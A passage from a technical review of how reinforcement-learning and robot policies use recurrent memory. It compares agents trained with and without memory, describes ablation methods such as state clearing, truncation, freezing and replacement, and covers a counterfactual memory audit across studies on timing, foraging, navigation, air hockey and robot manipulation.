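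Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, looked for a connection between movement and judgement. They trained three rats and a mouse to listen to two tones and report, by going left or right, whether the gap between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. The animals could move freely while they listened. Each developed a pattern of head movements that it repeated across trials and days, and that was unrelated to the other animals' patterns.

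When the same interval led to different answers, one rat's body position began to differ within the first few hundred milliseconds, depending on whether it would later choose "long" or "short". A statistical model given only the animal's identity and the interval predicted 83.8 percent of choices. Adding head movements from the one-second window around the first tone raised this to 84.5 percent, and also adding information about the previous trial raised it to 85.0 percent.

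The improvement is small, and part of it came from movements made before the interval began. Those movements can't measure the interval, though they could bias the judgement, for example by giving the animal a head start on its usual routine. One rat hardly moved its head in the plane the camera recorded. Gouvêa and colleagues say that their results do not prove that movement drives the sense of time, and they recommend experiments that manipulate the environment.

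*A behavioral integration mechanism underlies action timing* (*Science Advances*, January 2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers used light to stimulate several groups of brain cells in mice during a timing task, which made the mice perform more or fewer actions while they waited. Their timing shifted in a consistent relation to the change in the number of actions. Activity in one dopamine pathway influenced timing only when it changed what the mice did while waiting, which is evidence against the possibility that stimulation affected an internal clock directly.

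Removing recurrence is the kind of intervention the gaze study lacked. It makes the comparison with animals more plausible, although the mice could still carry information in their brains from one moment to the next. They may have combined this internal memory with their movements, whereas the feedforward agent had only its movements to use.

Work on rats also shows why the timing of a removal matters. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced a pathway from the motor cortex in rats learning a task that produces highly regular movements. The rats needed the pathway to learn the skill, but silencing it afterwards had no effect on their performance. Similarly, the failure of agents trained without memory does not show that an agent trained with memory still needs it to act.

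### When timing and not timing earn the same reward

In *Chronocooked*, a set of timing tasks in a small simulated kitchen, the agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup to cook and takes the soup to a counter. Pednekar and colleagues compared a non-recurrent network with two recurrent ones, an LSTM and the more biologically inspired CTRNN.

In the simplest task, the oven has an invisible timer and the agent can collect the soup only after a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24. There is no penalty for trying too early. The non-recurrent agent tried the oven almost immediately and kept trying until it got the soup. The larger recurrent networks usually waited, and they waited longer when the soup took longer to cook. Both approaches deliver the soup and earn the same reward of 1, but only waiting shows that the agent knows something about how long the soup takes.

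The agents learned different strategies, but the difference appears only in what they did before the soup was ready, not in their rewards. In this task, the memoryless agent relied on the oven to show when the time was up, without even building an external clock.

Pednekar and colleagues also counted how many different sequences of actions each agent used while waiting. They take a single repeated sequence as a sign of an "embodied" clock made of the agent's own actions, and many different sequences as a sign of internal timing. But an agent can use few sequences without relying on them to keep time. The non-recurrent agent used few while repeatedly trying the oven, and an agent with an internal clock could also have a habit of waiting in one particular way.

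In another task, the agent must use how long the oven ran to decide where to take the soup. The oven runs for either a short or a long time and then shows that the soup is ready. The agent must take the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. The researchers tested 14 pairs of durations, such as 4 and 12 steps. The second column of results below covers only the runs in which the agent had learned to deliver soup at all.

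| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Successful at sorting short from long |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recurrent | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The two columns show different kinds of failure. The smallest recurrent networks usually failed to learn the basic task, but those that learned it could also tell the durations apart. The non-recurrent network always learned the basic task but rarely managed to tell the durations apart.

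Pednekar and colleagues contrast this with the success of the feedforward gaze agent. A difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. In the kitchen, an agent could walk along a fixed route while the oven runs, so that its position indicates how much time has passed. But when the soup is ready, the agent must return to the oven to collect it before choosing a counter. Unless it stands in a different place there after a long wait than after a short one, its position no longer indicates how long it waited. The gaze agent never has to return to a common point between measuring the interval and using the measurement.

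Another result supports this explanation. In a version where the agent had to take the soup out close to a target time, with no signal that the time had come, the non-recurrent network could succeed, though in only one run when the timing had to be exact. A walk away from the oven and back could last the right amount of time, so returning would not destroy any information the agent still needed. However, Pednekar and colleagues do not trace the network's route, so this account of its success remains a conjecture.

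### Getting lost without recurrence

In some environments, a memoryless agent does not find a good substitute for internal state. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated landscape in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The landscape is a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout in each episode, and the agent sees only the 9-by-11 block of cells around it, about 1 percent of the grid.

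At each step, the agent receives a constant reward of 0.1, plus 0.1 for each of health, food, water and energy that is above half its maximum and minus 0.1 for each that is below. Food runs out locally for a time, so the agent has to leave a feeding area and later find its way back or find another one.

The standard agent that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained had a recurrent network with 512 units. It first explored in widening loops and then began to return to places it had already visited, often by direct routes. Agents trained with a feedforward network instead performed much worse. They often got trapped in small loops and survived for significantly fewer steps.

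One would expect such loops from aliasing like that in Kaelbling and colleagues' office building example. Choosing at random may eventually break a loop, but it doesn't give the agent a record of where it has already searched.

The agent's position persists both in ForageWorld and on the timing screen, but the gaze agent can also see where it is looking relative to a familiar layout. The foraging agent sees only the cells around it, in a landscape that is new to it. Its position may reflect its whole journey, but it can't work out that journey from those cells.

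Some of the performance loss could come from reduced capacity if replacing the recurrent network also reduced the number of adjustable weights. Shrinking the recurrent network to 64 units also reduced performance substantially, although an LSTM with 8 units was enough for the gaze task. The agent's looping makes a lack of memory the more likely main cause, but the paper illustrates this looping with only one path.

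Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers should study such paths routinely because reward curves can hide them. In one experiment that left memory intact, they restricted the agent's view to the area in front of it, and the final scores concealed large differences in how it explored. The agent without recurrence did score poorly, but weak defence against predators or poor control of hunger could equally have caused that. Its path suggests that the problem was navigation.

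Across 7,978 decisions about which feeding area to revisit, the recurrent agents tended to choose places they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to avoid places where they had met more predators. This pattern suggests that they remember what they found in each place. That explanation is more plausible because agents trained without recurrence fail, but testing it requires disturbing the memory of an agent that already makes these choices.

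## Removing memory from an agent that was trained with it

The ForageWorld agents trained without recurrence may have learned a different way to navigate, so their failure cannot show what the recurrent agents rely on. Testing that requires interfering with the recurrent agents' internal state without changing anything else about them.

### Two separate questions

Removing memory after training tests whether a particular trained agent depends on its internal state, whereas removing it before training tests whether training can produce a memoryless agent that does the task. A trained agent may depend on its memory even if a memoryless agent could have learned the task. It might also be able to do the task without its memory even if training without memory fails.

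The wide corridor task of Déletang and colleagues can be solved without internal state, but their LSTM agent might still rely on it. If the agent has learned to turn according to a stored cue, regardless of which wall is nearby, clearing its state before the junction will make it fail at a task that a memoryless agent can do.

The opposite case arises because memory can help an agent learn, as it did when Deverett and colleagues shortened the timing agents' training segments. A recurrent agent might use its memory during training to find a useful path for its gaze, and afterwards follow that path without using its internal state, even if agents trained without memory never find it.

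The two answers must agree only when the observations provably lack the necessary information. In the narrow T-maze, no memoryless policy does better than guessing, so an agent that always turns the correct way must be using internal state.

Setting an LSTM's state to zero can remove memory from a trained agent or make an agent learn without memory from the start. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) set the state to zero before every step in both training and evaluation, so this is an ablation before training. The memoryless agent has as many weights as the intact LSTM agent, although the 4,096 weights that process the previous state receive only zeros. The task was to find a red ball in a small grid world within 32 steps, for a reward that shrank with time.

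An ordinary LSTM agent beat a memoryless network by 25 percentage points. But when Reveron-Fonseca supplied the current time step as an extra input, the LSTM with its state erased came within about 5 points of the intact one. Most of the apparent benefit of memory on this task came from knowing the time step. Clearing the ordinary LSTM agent's state after training could not have shown this, because that agent had never learned to use the time step as an input.

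### Ways to disturb the state

Each procedure below changes the normal update, mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ), and leaves the trained functions f and π as they are.

| Procedure | Update | What the agent still has |
|---|---|---|
| Clear at every step | mₜ = f(0, oₜ) | The current observation |
| Clear once, at step j | mⱼ = f(0, oⱼ), then the normal update | Observations from step j onward |
| Rebuild from the last k observations | Start from 0 and apply f to oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ in turn | The last k observations |
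| Freeze at step j | mₜ = f(mⱼ, oₜ) for every t > j | Observations up to step j, and the current one |
| Add noise | mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁ + εₜ, oₜ), where εₜ is random | A blurred record of the whole past |

Clearing the state at every step removes very recent information along with the old. An agent that needs two successive frames to judge the speed of a ball will fail, even if it never uses anything older. Rebuilding the state from only the last k observations, also called truncation, avoids this problem. With k = 1 it is the same as clearing at every step, and with k as long as the episode it changes nothing. Performance at values in between shows how far back the useful information reaches. Truncation takes more computing time, because each action requires k updates of the network instead of one.

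When an experimenter clears the state only once, the result depends on when they clear it. Na, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *T4CT*, studied a task in which a robot arm sees a colour and later has to pick the cube of that colour from five. They trained a simple classifier to identify the demonstrator's chosen cube from the current images and the arm's position. Its accuracy was no better than chance (20 percent) when the cubes appeared, but reached 97 percent two frames later because the arm was already moving towards its target. Clearing a robot's memory then would probably do little harm, even though the task needs memory.

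A robot hand that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to manipulate a Rubik's Cube shows a milder form of the same effect. The policy's state accumulated information about how the particular hand and cube behaved. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that when the researchers cleared this state in simulation after the tenth or thirtieth move, the time the hand needed for a move rose sharply but stayed well below its level at the start of the trial. The paper attributes this remaining advantage to the hand having already been working with the cube, which left it in a better position to continue. That position is a trace of the earlier moves that clearing the network did not remove.

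Freezing the memory at step j separates older from newer information, since the agent keeps what it stored before then but can't add to it. Adding noise removes information gradually. In a memory cell whose forget gate stays at 1, independent noise with standard deviation σ at every step builds up to a standard deviation of σ√n after n steps. Weak noise therefore damages old information more than recent information. An experimenter can vary σ to estimate how precise the stored information has to be.

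### Navigating without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without vision. At each step, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It has no sensor for detecting walls. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. The agent's network is a three-layer LSTM.

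The agent reached its goal in 95.1 percent of episodes in houses it had never entered. It usually did so by following walls, so its routes were longer than necessary. It scored 62.9 percent on SPL, which multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

Wijmans and colleagues then truncated the trained agent's memory. At every step t they computed

(hᵢ, cᵢ) = LSTM(oᵢ, (hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁)) for i = t−k+1, …, t

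starting from (hₜ₋ₖ, cₜ₋ₖ) = (0, 0), where c is the content of the memory cells and h is what the rest of the network reads from them. With k = 1, success fell to almost 0 percent. It rose as k increased and did not level off until about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 metres on average.

The agent probably fails at k = 1 because it can't tell when it has hit a wall. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and it can only notice this by comparing its position with the previous one. If it can't, it receives the same observation again and tends to repeat the same action. The intact agent does keep track of collisions, since a linear classifier identified from its internal state, with 98 percent accuracy, whether the last action had ended in one. But comparing positions takes only two observations, so the continued improvement up to about 1,000 steps is much better evidence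 of long memory than the collapse at k = 1.

Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 1,000 is not exact. A truncated agent is like one that began its episode k steps ago somewhere else in the house, but an agent that really began there might not have taken the same k steps. In training, an empty state also always came with a position reading of zero, because the agent measures its position from its starting point. Truncation in the middle of an episode combines an empty state with a position several metres away.

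They also trained new agents whose memory was limited to k observations from the start of training. These did better than the original agent did when its memory was truncated to the same k. Truncation therefore exaggerates how much history the task requires, although it correctly shows that the original agent depends on its history. The largest limit they had the compute to train was 256 observations, and those agents still did worse than the agent with unlimited memory. Part of that shortfall may come from the training itself. A longer limit requires proportionally more compute and in effect enlarges the batches the network learns from, which can hurt learning. Performance did not always improve as the limit grew.

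In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues moved an agent's memory to a second agent, which they call a probe, instead of removing it. After the first agent had travelled from a starting point to its goal, they copied its final internal state into the probe as the probe's initial state. They trained the probe by reinforcement learning to make the same journey starting with such states, so it learned to use them. The probe's SPL was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the original agent. It took shortcuts and left out detours, and it did equally well on the journey back.

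The comparison with 62.9 percent overstates the memory's value. Probes that started with an all-zero state, or with the state of an untrained network led along the same route, scored about 13 points lower than the probe with the real memory. They still scored roughly 72 percent, higher than the original agent, partly because the probes attempted only the journeys on which that agent had succeeded. The 13-point difference is the fair estimate of what the memory contributed.

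The transplant shows that the final state contains usable information about the house. It does not show that the original agent used this information, because the probe had its own training in how to read it. Truncation gives the missing evidence, since it changes the original agent's own behaviour. (Putting another episode's memory into the same trained agent is a different test, which can show whether the content of the memory steers its choices.)

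### Air hockey with a hidden puck

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy for Robot Air Hockey* (Fan and Obst, 2026) uses a simulated air hockey task in which a robot arm has to defend its goal while it temporarily cannot see the puck. The puck is first visible for 100 milliseconds, during which the arm is locked in place so that it cannot store the puck's direction in its own position. The arm is released at the moment the puck disappears from the observations, and the puck stays hidden for up to 400 milliseconds in the main tests.

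Many of the shots come in pairs designed to create aliasing. Both pucks in a pair are at almost the same point when tracking stops, but they have arrived from different directions and continue towards opposite sides of the goal. The observations at that moment are bit-for-bit identical but require different actions.

Fan and Obst trained a recurrent agent with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a predictive model of the environment, and a memoryless agent with PPO, another widely used method. When the puck was always visible, the recurrent agent saved 99.6 percent of shots and the memoryless agent saved 90.7 percent. When the puck was hidden for 400 milliseconds, they saved 96.9 and 33.3 percent. The agents also differ in learning method and network, but the gap between them was much smaller when the puck stayed visible, which suggests that memory is the main reason the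 gap widened.

After training, they cleared the recurrent agent's state once, at the start of the blackout. In that set of runs, its save rate fell from 96.0 to 50.2 percent. The agent therefore relied heavily on what it had stored during the 100 milliseconds when it saw the puck.

The agent with the cleared state still did better than the memoryless agent, which is unsurprising because it lost its past only once. Its state worked normally afterwards, so when the puck reappeared, the agent could estimate the puck's speed from successive observations, which the memoryless agent can never do.

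Fan and Obst also trained smaller networks to imitate the recurrent agent. A memoryless network saved 44.4 percent of shots during a 400-millisecond blackout. It saved 50.9 percent of the paired shots, about what one would expect of an agent that must begin its response to both shots in the same way. A non-recurrent network that received the last ten puck observations saved 86.0 percent, even though those observations covered only about 200 milliseconds and so included no visible puck position during the second half of the blackout.

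Fan and Obst leave the reason open but mention the robot's current state as a possibility. If so, this would be off-loading. While the last puck positions are still in the window, the network could start moving the arm to the correct side. Once they are gone, the arm's position would show which side that was. An agent's success with a short history does not show that the history alone covers the whole delay.

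### Unfamiliar states

The main objection to ablation after training is that the network may never have encountered the cleared state during training. Training adjusts an agent's weights to the combinations of observation and internal state that occur in it, and an all-zero state occurs only at the start of an episode. Zeroing the state in the middle of an episode may therefore produce arbitrary actions. The agent would then fail because the experimenter had disrupted its network, even though it might have performed well without the information that the state contained.

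An all-zero state is not necessarily neutral either. Suppose that the LSTM timing agent responds when its counter has fallen back to zero. If an experimenter sets the counter to zero halfway through its countdown, it wrongly indicates that the time is up, and the agent responds too early.

There is evidence that unusual states disrupt recurrent agents. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) added noise to a single past observation in recorded episodes. The disturbance stayed in the recurrent state and, long afterwards, still changed which action the agent preferred. The paper also shuffled the first few observations of an episode, so that any later effect had to come through memory, and again found that agents with memory were not robust.

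A similar mismatch was already a concern in training. When an agent learns from stored experience, the stored internal states come from an earlier version of its network and may no longer suit the current one. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem, which they called recurrent state staleness, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The objection about disruption applies only when the agent fails. If an agent performs as well as before with its state cleared at every step, it evidently can do without its memory, though it may normally use both the memory and a cue, and rely on the cue alone when the memory is gone.

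One of several controls that help to interpret a failure is to rebuild the network's state from recent observations. Real inputs produce this state, so it is less strange to the network than a blank one. It may still be misleading, because in training a state containing only a few observations meant that the episode had just begun.

Another control is to apply the same disturbance when the agent should not need its memory. If performance drops there too, disruption is the likely cause. The air hockey study lacks this control. Only a blackout triggered the reset, so the researchers erased nothing in the episodes without a blackout, and all 225 episode records were therefore identical. A figure caption nevertheless describes erasing the state during visible tracking as having no effect. A proper control would clear the state while leaving the puck in view. The agent could then recover the puck's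 speed within a few steps, so a large drop in saves would point to disruption.

The paired shots partly make up for this. They guarantee that the observations at the start of the blackout do not contain the necessary information, so some of the 45.8-point loss must come from missing information, but they don't show how much.

The remaining control is to train a new agent with the same limited history from the start, as Wijmans and colleagues did. Because its network was trained with little memory, the limit doesn't disrupt it. However, the new agent may have learned a strategy that the original one never used. A researcher could instead clear the state at random times during the original training, so that the network has already encountered cleared states before the test. But this changes the agent under study and would encourage it to depend less on its memory.

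### When clearing costs more than training without memory

*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons with the same robot system and the same amount of recent history. Its model uses camera images to choose the robot's next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a separate policy with fixed weights carries it out. The model receives the last eight images directly. Older images can influence it only through a recurrent state, which it updates with every image. Park and colleagues trained the model without reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions they built from recorded demonstrations.

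They tested it on 16 tasks in four groups. In Counting tasks, the robot must repeat an action a certain number of times. In Permanence tasks, it must keep track of hidden objects. Reference tasks depend on earlier events, such as the order in which someone placed objects, and Imitation tasks depend on a demonstrated movement. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Intact | State rebuilt from last 8 images | Trained without memory | State frozen after the demonstration |
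|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 67.0 | 16.0 | 41.5 | 13.0 |
| Permanence | 49.5 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Reference | 65.3 | 26.0 | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Imitation | 47.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| All | 57.3 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 |

Clearing the trained model's state before each decision and rebuilding it from the last eight images reduced its success rate from 57.3 to 26.8 percent. A model trained and tested with only the last eight images reached 38.2 percent. The 30.5-point drop measures how much the finished model depends on its state. The 19.1-point difference between the original model and the one trained on eight images is a better guide to how much memory helps on these tasks, at least with this way of training.

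Both models had the same eight images, so the difference of 11.4 points between the two lower figures must come from what they had learned to do with them. The model trained without memory may have learned to use clues in the recent images that the model trained with memory never needed. Alternatively, the rebuilt state may have misled the model trained with memory, which had learned to rely on its state.

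More than half of the difference comes from the Counting tasks, where the second explanation is especially plausible. During training, a state that contained only eight images occurred near the start of an episode, when the robot had completed few repetitions or none. A model with such a state could easily act as if most of the work remained. The model trained without memory did not learn this association, and it may have learned to judge progress from the scene or to stop after a typical number of repetitions. The two models did equally well in the Permanence tasks, so there is no sign that the rebuilt state did extra damage there.

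The intact model's figures are averages over three evaluation runs, and the others come from single runs. Each group contains 200 test episodes, so the 9-point gap in Imitation is only about two standard errors. The 25.5-point gap in Counting is much too large to be chance.

Freezing provides the control that the air hockey study lacks. Park and colleagues let the model store the demonstration but nothing that happened while the robot was acting. In the Imitation tasks, where the demonstration contains what the robot needs, success hardly changed, falling from 47.5 to 46.0 percent. Altering the state is therefore not enough to make this model fail. In the Counting tasks, which have no demonstration, freezing left the model with little more than the instruction and the recent images, and success fell to 13.0 percent. This is close to the 16.0 percent after rebuilding, as expected if the two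 procedures remove the same information.

In a further test, they kept the demonstration out of the state and let the model store everything afterwards. Success in Imitation fell to 10.5 percent, lower than the 26.0 percent after rebuilding the state from eight images, even though they had removed less of the history. One possible reason is that the rebuilt state still contained the end of the demonstration during the robot's first few decisions. In any case, the size of a drop does not directly measure how much information the experimenter removed.

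Clearing a trained agent's memory sometimes lowers performance about as much as training the agent without memory. The policy of Na and colleagues, which learned by imitating demonstrations, stores the past in a matrix that it rewrites during each episode. On a benchmark of five simulated tasks, clearing this matrix before every decision reduced success from 85.6 to 33.2 percent. A version trained without the matrix reached 36.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This similarity leaves little of the drop to attribute to the disruption of clearing a memory that the policy was trained to use.

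On a second benchmark, which has nine two-armed tasks, clearing the matrix reduced success from 78.4 to 1.3 percent. Na and colleagues built their policy on a pretrained robot policy that has no memory, which had reached 10.4 percent on the same benchmark. The two policies differ in more than memory, but clearing the matrix probably did some damage beyond the loss of information.

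## Whether memory guides the choice or only alters the action

If clearing an agent's internal state changes what it does, the state affects its actions, but that effect may have nothing to do with the information the agent needs. For example, an agent that should turn left after one sign and right after another might turn left after both, but slightly earlier with one memory than with the other.

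Researchers can test whether the content of a memory determines the choice by replacing the memory instead of removing it. They give a trained agent the internal state or stored history from another episode and keep its current observation the same. If memory guides the choice, the agent should do what would have been right in the other episode. A replacement is also less likely than a blank state to disrupt the network, because it comes from a real episode.

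### How little a changed outcome can mean

Luo, Xie and colleagues (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026) tested a robot policy trained by imitation to touch a cube of the colour it had been shown. The policy made two attempts at each task. At the start of the second attempt, the researchers altered the records the policy had stored during the first, and counted how often this turned a success into a failure or the reverse. When they repeated a run without altering anything, the outcome never changed.

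| Change to the stored records | Outcomes that changed (388 pairs of runs) |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Records of the same colour from another episode | 13.1% |
| Records of a different colour | 14.2% |

Replacing the remembered colour with a different one changed about one outcome in seven, but a tiny numerical change that left the colour intact changed almost as many. The first result therefore does not show that the remembered colour decided those outcomes. Small differences can grow during an episode because each action affects the next observation. Part of the effect may also come from the procedure for inserting altered records, which the exact repeats did not use.

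The result does not rule out that the policy can use a remembered colour. The policy saw the colour again in the second attempt, so it did not need the old records, and its success was also close to chance. The altered records also did not reach every decision intact.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested a simple program that chooses a drawer by reading stored records. A record with a different fact changed all 401 of its decisions, while the tiny change and a record with the same fact changed none, as would be expected if the content of the memory determines the choice.

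### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, developed the Counterfactual Memory Audit, a test that examines a single decision and records which option the policy chooses. In one task, Put Back, a robot moves a block from one of four mats to the centre, presses a button and then has to return the block to its original mat. By then the mats are empty, so the robot can't see where the block came from.

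The audit has four steps:

1. Create two pasts using only movements that belong to the task. In one past the block starts on mat A, and in the other on mat B. The policy updates its memory normally in each.
2. Bring both pasts to the same present. The camera images, the arm's position, the instruction, the controller's settings and the clocks must all be exactly equal. Pairs that fail this check are excluded, whatever the policy does.
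3. Ask the trained policy for an action once with each memory, using the same random numbers both times.
4. Save both actions, then score each one as if the block had come from mat A and again as if it had come from mat B. The policy never receives this information.

Many robot policies generate their actions from random noise, so the comparison uses the same random numbers for both actions. With the noise and the present held equal, only the memory can make the actions differ. The arm is also in the same position after both pasts, so its position cannot indicate the original mat, which rules out off-loading at that moment.

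### Sensitivity, choice, value and reliability

The audit has four levels, each stricter than the last. Sensitivity is the average difference between the two actions, whether or not that difference is useful. An action is a short sequence of motor commands.

Choice depends on which option the action favours. An action scores +1 if it selects the right option for a given past, −1 if it selects the other and 0 if it clearly selects neither. In Put Back, it selects a mat only if it brings the block closer to that mat than to the other by a margin of 5 percent of the distance between them. The faithfulness score is

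F = average of ½[Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

where A₀ is the action the policy produces with the memory of past 0, Y₀ is the score of an action under past 0, and A₁ and Y₁ are the same for past 1. F equals the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones.

Testing five pairs once each gives ten choices. If six are correct, three are wrong and one is ambiguous, F = (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. A policy that always goes to the same mat in a pair, whatever its memory, is right for one past and wrong for the other, so half its choices are correct and F is 0.

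Value measures how much the matching memory improves physical progress toward the right target:

U = average of ½[V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

Here V₀ and V₁ measure the progress an action makes under each past. A policy can choose the right direction but hardly move the block, which would give it a high F and a low U.

Reliability counts pairs instead of averaging over them. A pair is fully reliable only if the policy chooses correctly with both memories under every set of random numbers. The Put Back test used three sets, so a fully reliable pair requires six correct choices.

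### Two tasks with similar sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to Mem-0, a policy that learned from demonstrations and keeps a bank of past observations. Besides Put Back, they tested Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical-looking blocks using a third tray. They examined a later decision in that task, after the robot has lifted a block but before it has chosen an empty tray.

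| | Put Back | Later Swap decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Faithfulness, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the memory altered the motor commands slightly more in Swap than in Put Back, but in Swap it never changed which tray the robot chose. A test that measured only the change in motor commands would have made Swap look like the better example of memory use.

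The memory guided choices in Put Back, though imperfectly. In a separate set of 48 pairs, the researchers added one of two irrelevant detours to the policy's history. The policy chose correctly about 75 percent of the time with either detour, so it was not merely responding to any difference in its history.

The standard for a reliable pair is strict. If every choice were independently correct with probability 0.729, only about 10 of the 64 pairs would meet it, whereas 20 did. The errors were concentrated on one mat, which the policy chose correctly 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 to 97.9 percent for the other three. If each mat appeared in half the pairs, as these rates suggest, at least 17 of the 20 reliable pairs did not involve the difficult mat. The policy therefore seems to use its memory fairly well for three mats and badly for the fourth. Zhang and colleagues did not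 vary the mats' positions, so they can't explain the difference.

Before the audit, Mem-0 succeeded in all 20 ordinary episodes of Put Back and 19 of 20 of Swap. It may correct a bad choice later in an episode, but the environment may also help it. Na and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the current images and joint positions from demonstrations of these tasks. Because the robot's earlier actions had left traces in the scene, the classifier could identify the next movement that should depend on memory with 98 percent accuracy in Put Back (chance was 30 percent) and 96 percent in Swap (chance was 55 percent).

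The audit removes such traces by making the present situation identical. Mem-0 may normally use these traces to choose a tray in Swap, which would explain why its memory did not affect the choice once they were gone. Nobody has tested this directly.

The audited decisions may also differ from those the robot usually faces. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce their 24 Swap pairs exactly in ordinary episodes, but they found decisions of the same type in 86 of 96 untreated episodes. They classed 52 of the choices as correct, 22 as ambiguous and 12 as wrong.

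### Replacing the history during an episode

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the stored history partway through ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robot continue. They tested Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++, in 48 runs each. As a control, they rebuilt the robot's own history and put it back. The robot still succeeded in 47 runs with Mem-0 and all 48 with BridgeVLA++, so the procedure itself did little harm.

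When the history of an episode with a different original mat was inserted instead, the robot took the block to that episode's original mat in all 48 runs with each policy, so neither policy ever succeeded. This is much stronger evidence that memory guides the choice than a drop in success would be, because the inserted history predicts which wrong mat the robot chooses.

In a separate set of runs where the memory was cleared instead of replaced, Mem-0 succeeded in 5 of 24 episodes after an early clearing and 6 of 24 after a late one, about the rate expected from choosing among four mats at random. The robot's first sustained movement was toward the other episode's mat more often after replacement than after clearing, by 58 percentage points at the early stage and 67 at the late one.

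The effect of a replaced memory can take time to appear. After an early replacement, Mem-0's next action favoured neither mat in any run, but the robot later went to the mat from the inserted history every time. BridgeVLA++ made only ambiguous choices in the audit with an identical present, but followed the inserted history in every full run. An F of 0 can therefore mean either that the policy ignores its memory or that it has not yet committed to an option, and the share of ambiguous choices distinguishes the two. In the later Swap decision, no choices were ambiguous, so Mem-0 had committed to a tray and its memory had not affected the choice.

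Memory still matters elsewhere in Swap. Mem-0's bank contains the 30 most recent observations and an "anchor" from earlier in the episode. If the bank is cleared, the policy creates a new anchor from what it observes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cleared the bank, let the robot continue for a while and then restored different parts of it. Mem-0 succeeded in 26 of 36 episodes when they left its memory alone and in 6 when they cleared the bank and restored nothing. Restoring only the original anchor raised this to 20, and rebuilding the whole bank also gave 20. Most of the loss therefore came from the missing anchor, even though the policy did not use its memory to choose a tray at the audited moment.

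The effect of replacing an agent's memory is harder to interpret from success rates alone. Before every decision, Park and colleagues replaced their model's recurrent state with one from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task. Success fell from 57.3 to 36.6 percent, less than it fell when they rebuilt the state from the last eight images.

In the Counting tasks, the model succeeded 42.0 percent of the time with another episode's state but 16.0 percent with the rebuilt state. At the same point in another episode, the robot has probably completed a similar number of repetitions, so the borrowed state often contains roughly the right count. In the Reference tasks, where the relevant earlier events are more likely to differ between episodes, the two figures were nearly equal, at 28.0 and 26.0 percent. Confirming this explanation would require checking whether the robot's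 errors matched the other episode.

### The audit on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues repeated the audit on a two-armed robot, after retraining parts of Mem-0 for it. They used Put Back and a second task, Repick, in which the robot must choose an object based on an event it has observed. Each task had eight pairs and 32 runs.

The robot selected the correct target in 6 runs of Put Back and 8 of Repick, and the wrong one in 6 runs of each task. In most of the other runs it selected nothing. It completed the manipulation in only 9 runs of Put Back, and 5 of those ended at the wrong target. No pair in either task was correct in all four of its runs.

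Changing the random numbers altered the robot's joint movements about nine times as much as changing the memory did, so there is little sign that memory guided its choices. But the robot usually failed to choose anything, which makes it a poor subject for this test, and its low success rates may largely reflect trouble with the physical task.

### A cue that is stored but not used

Another common way to study memory is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a cue from an agent's internal state. Like the second agent in the memory transplant by Wijmans and colleagues, the probe is trained separately to read that state, so its success does not show that the original policy uses the information.

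A collision classifier was still 96 percent accurate when it used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the blind agent's internal state. This makes it plausible that the agent uses those numbers to respond to collisions, but showing that it does would require changing them and observing the agent's next move.

Na and colleagues traced a cue from memory to action in their task, where a policy must remember a colour and pick the matching cube from five. They compared their method, T4CT, with a policy that had the same kind of memory but standard imitation training. At the moment of choice, they replaced the memory with one from an episode with a different colour, keeping the observation and the random noise the same.

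| | Standard training | T4CT |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the colour from memory | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Action goes to the cube matching the original memory | 39% | 96% |
| Action goes to the cube matching a replaced memory | 16% | 95% |
| Choice changes when the memory changes | 11% | 99% |
| Choice changes when only the noise changes | 56% | 1% |

The probe could read the colour almost perfectly from either policy's memory, but only T4CT acted on it. With standard training, random noise influenced the choice far more than the remembered colour did.

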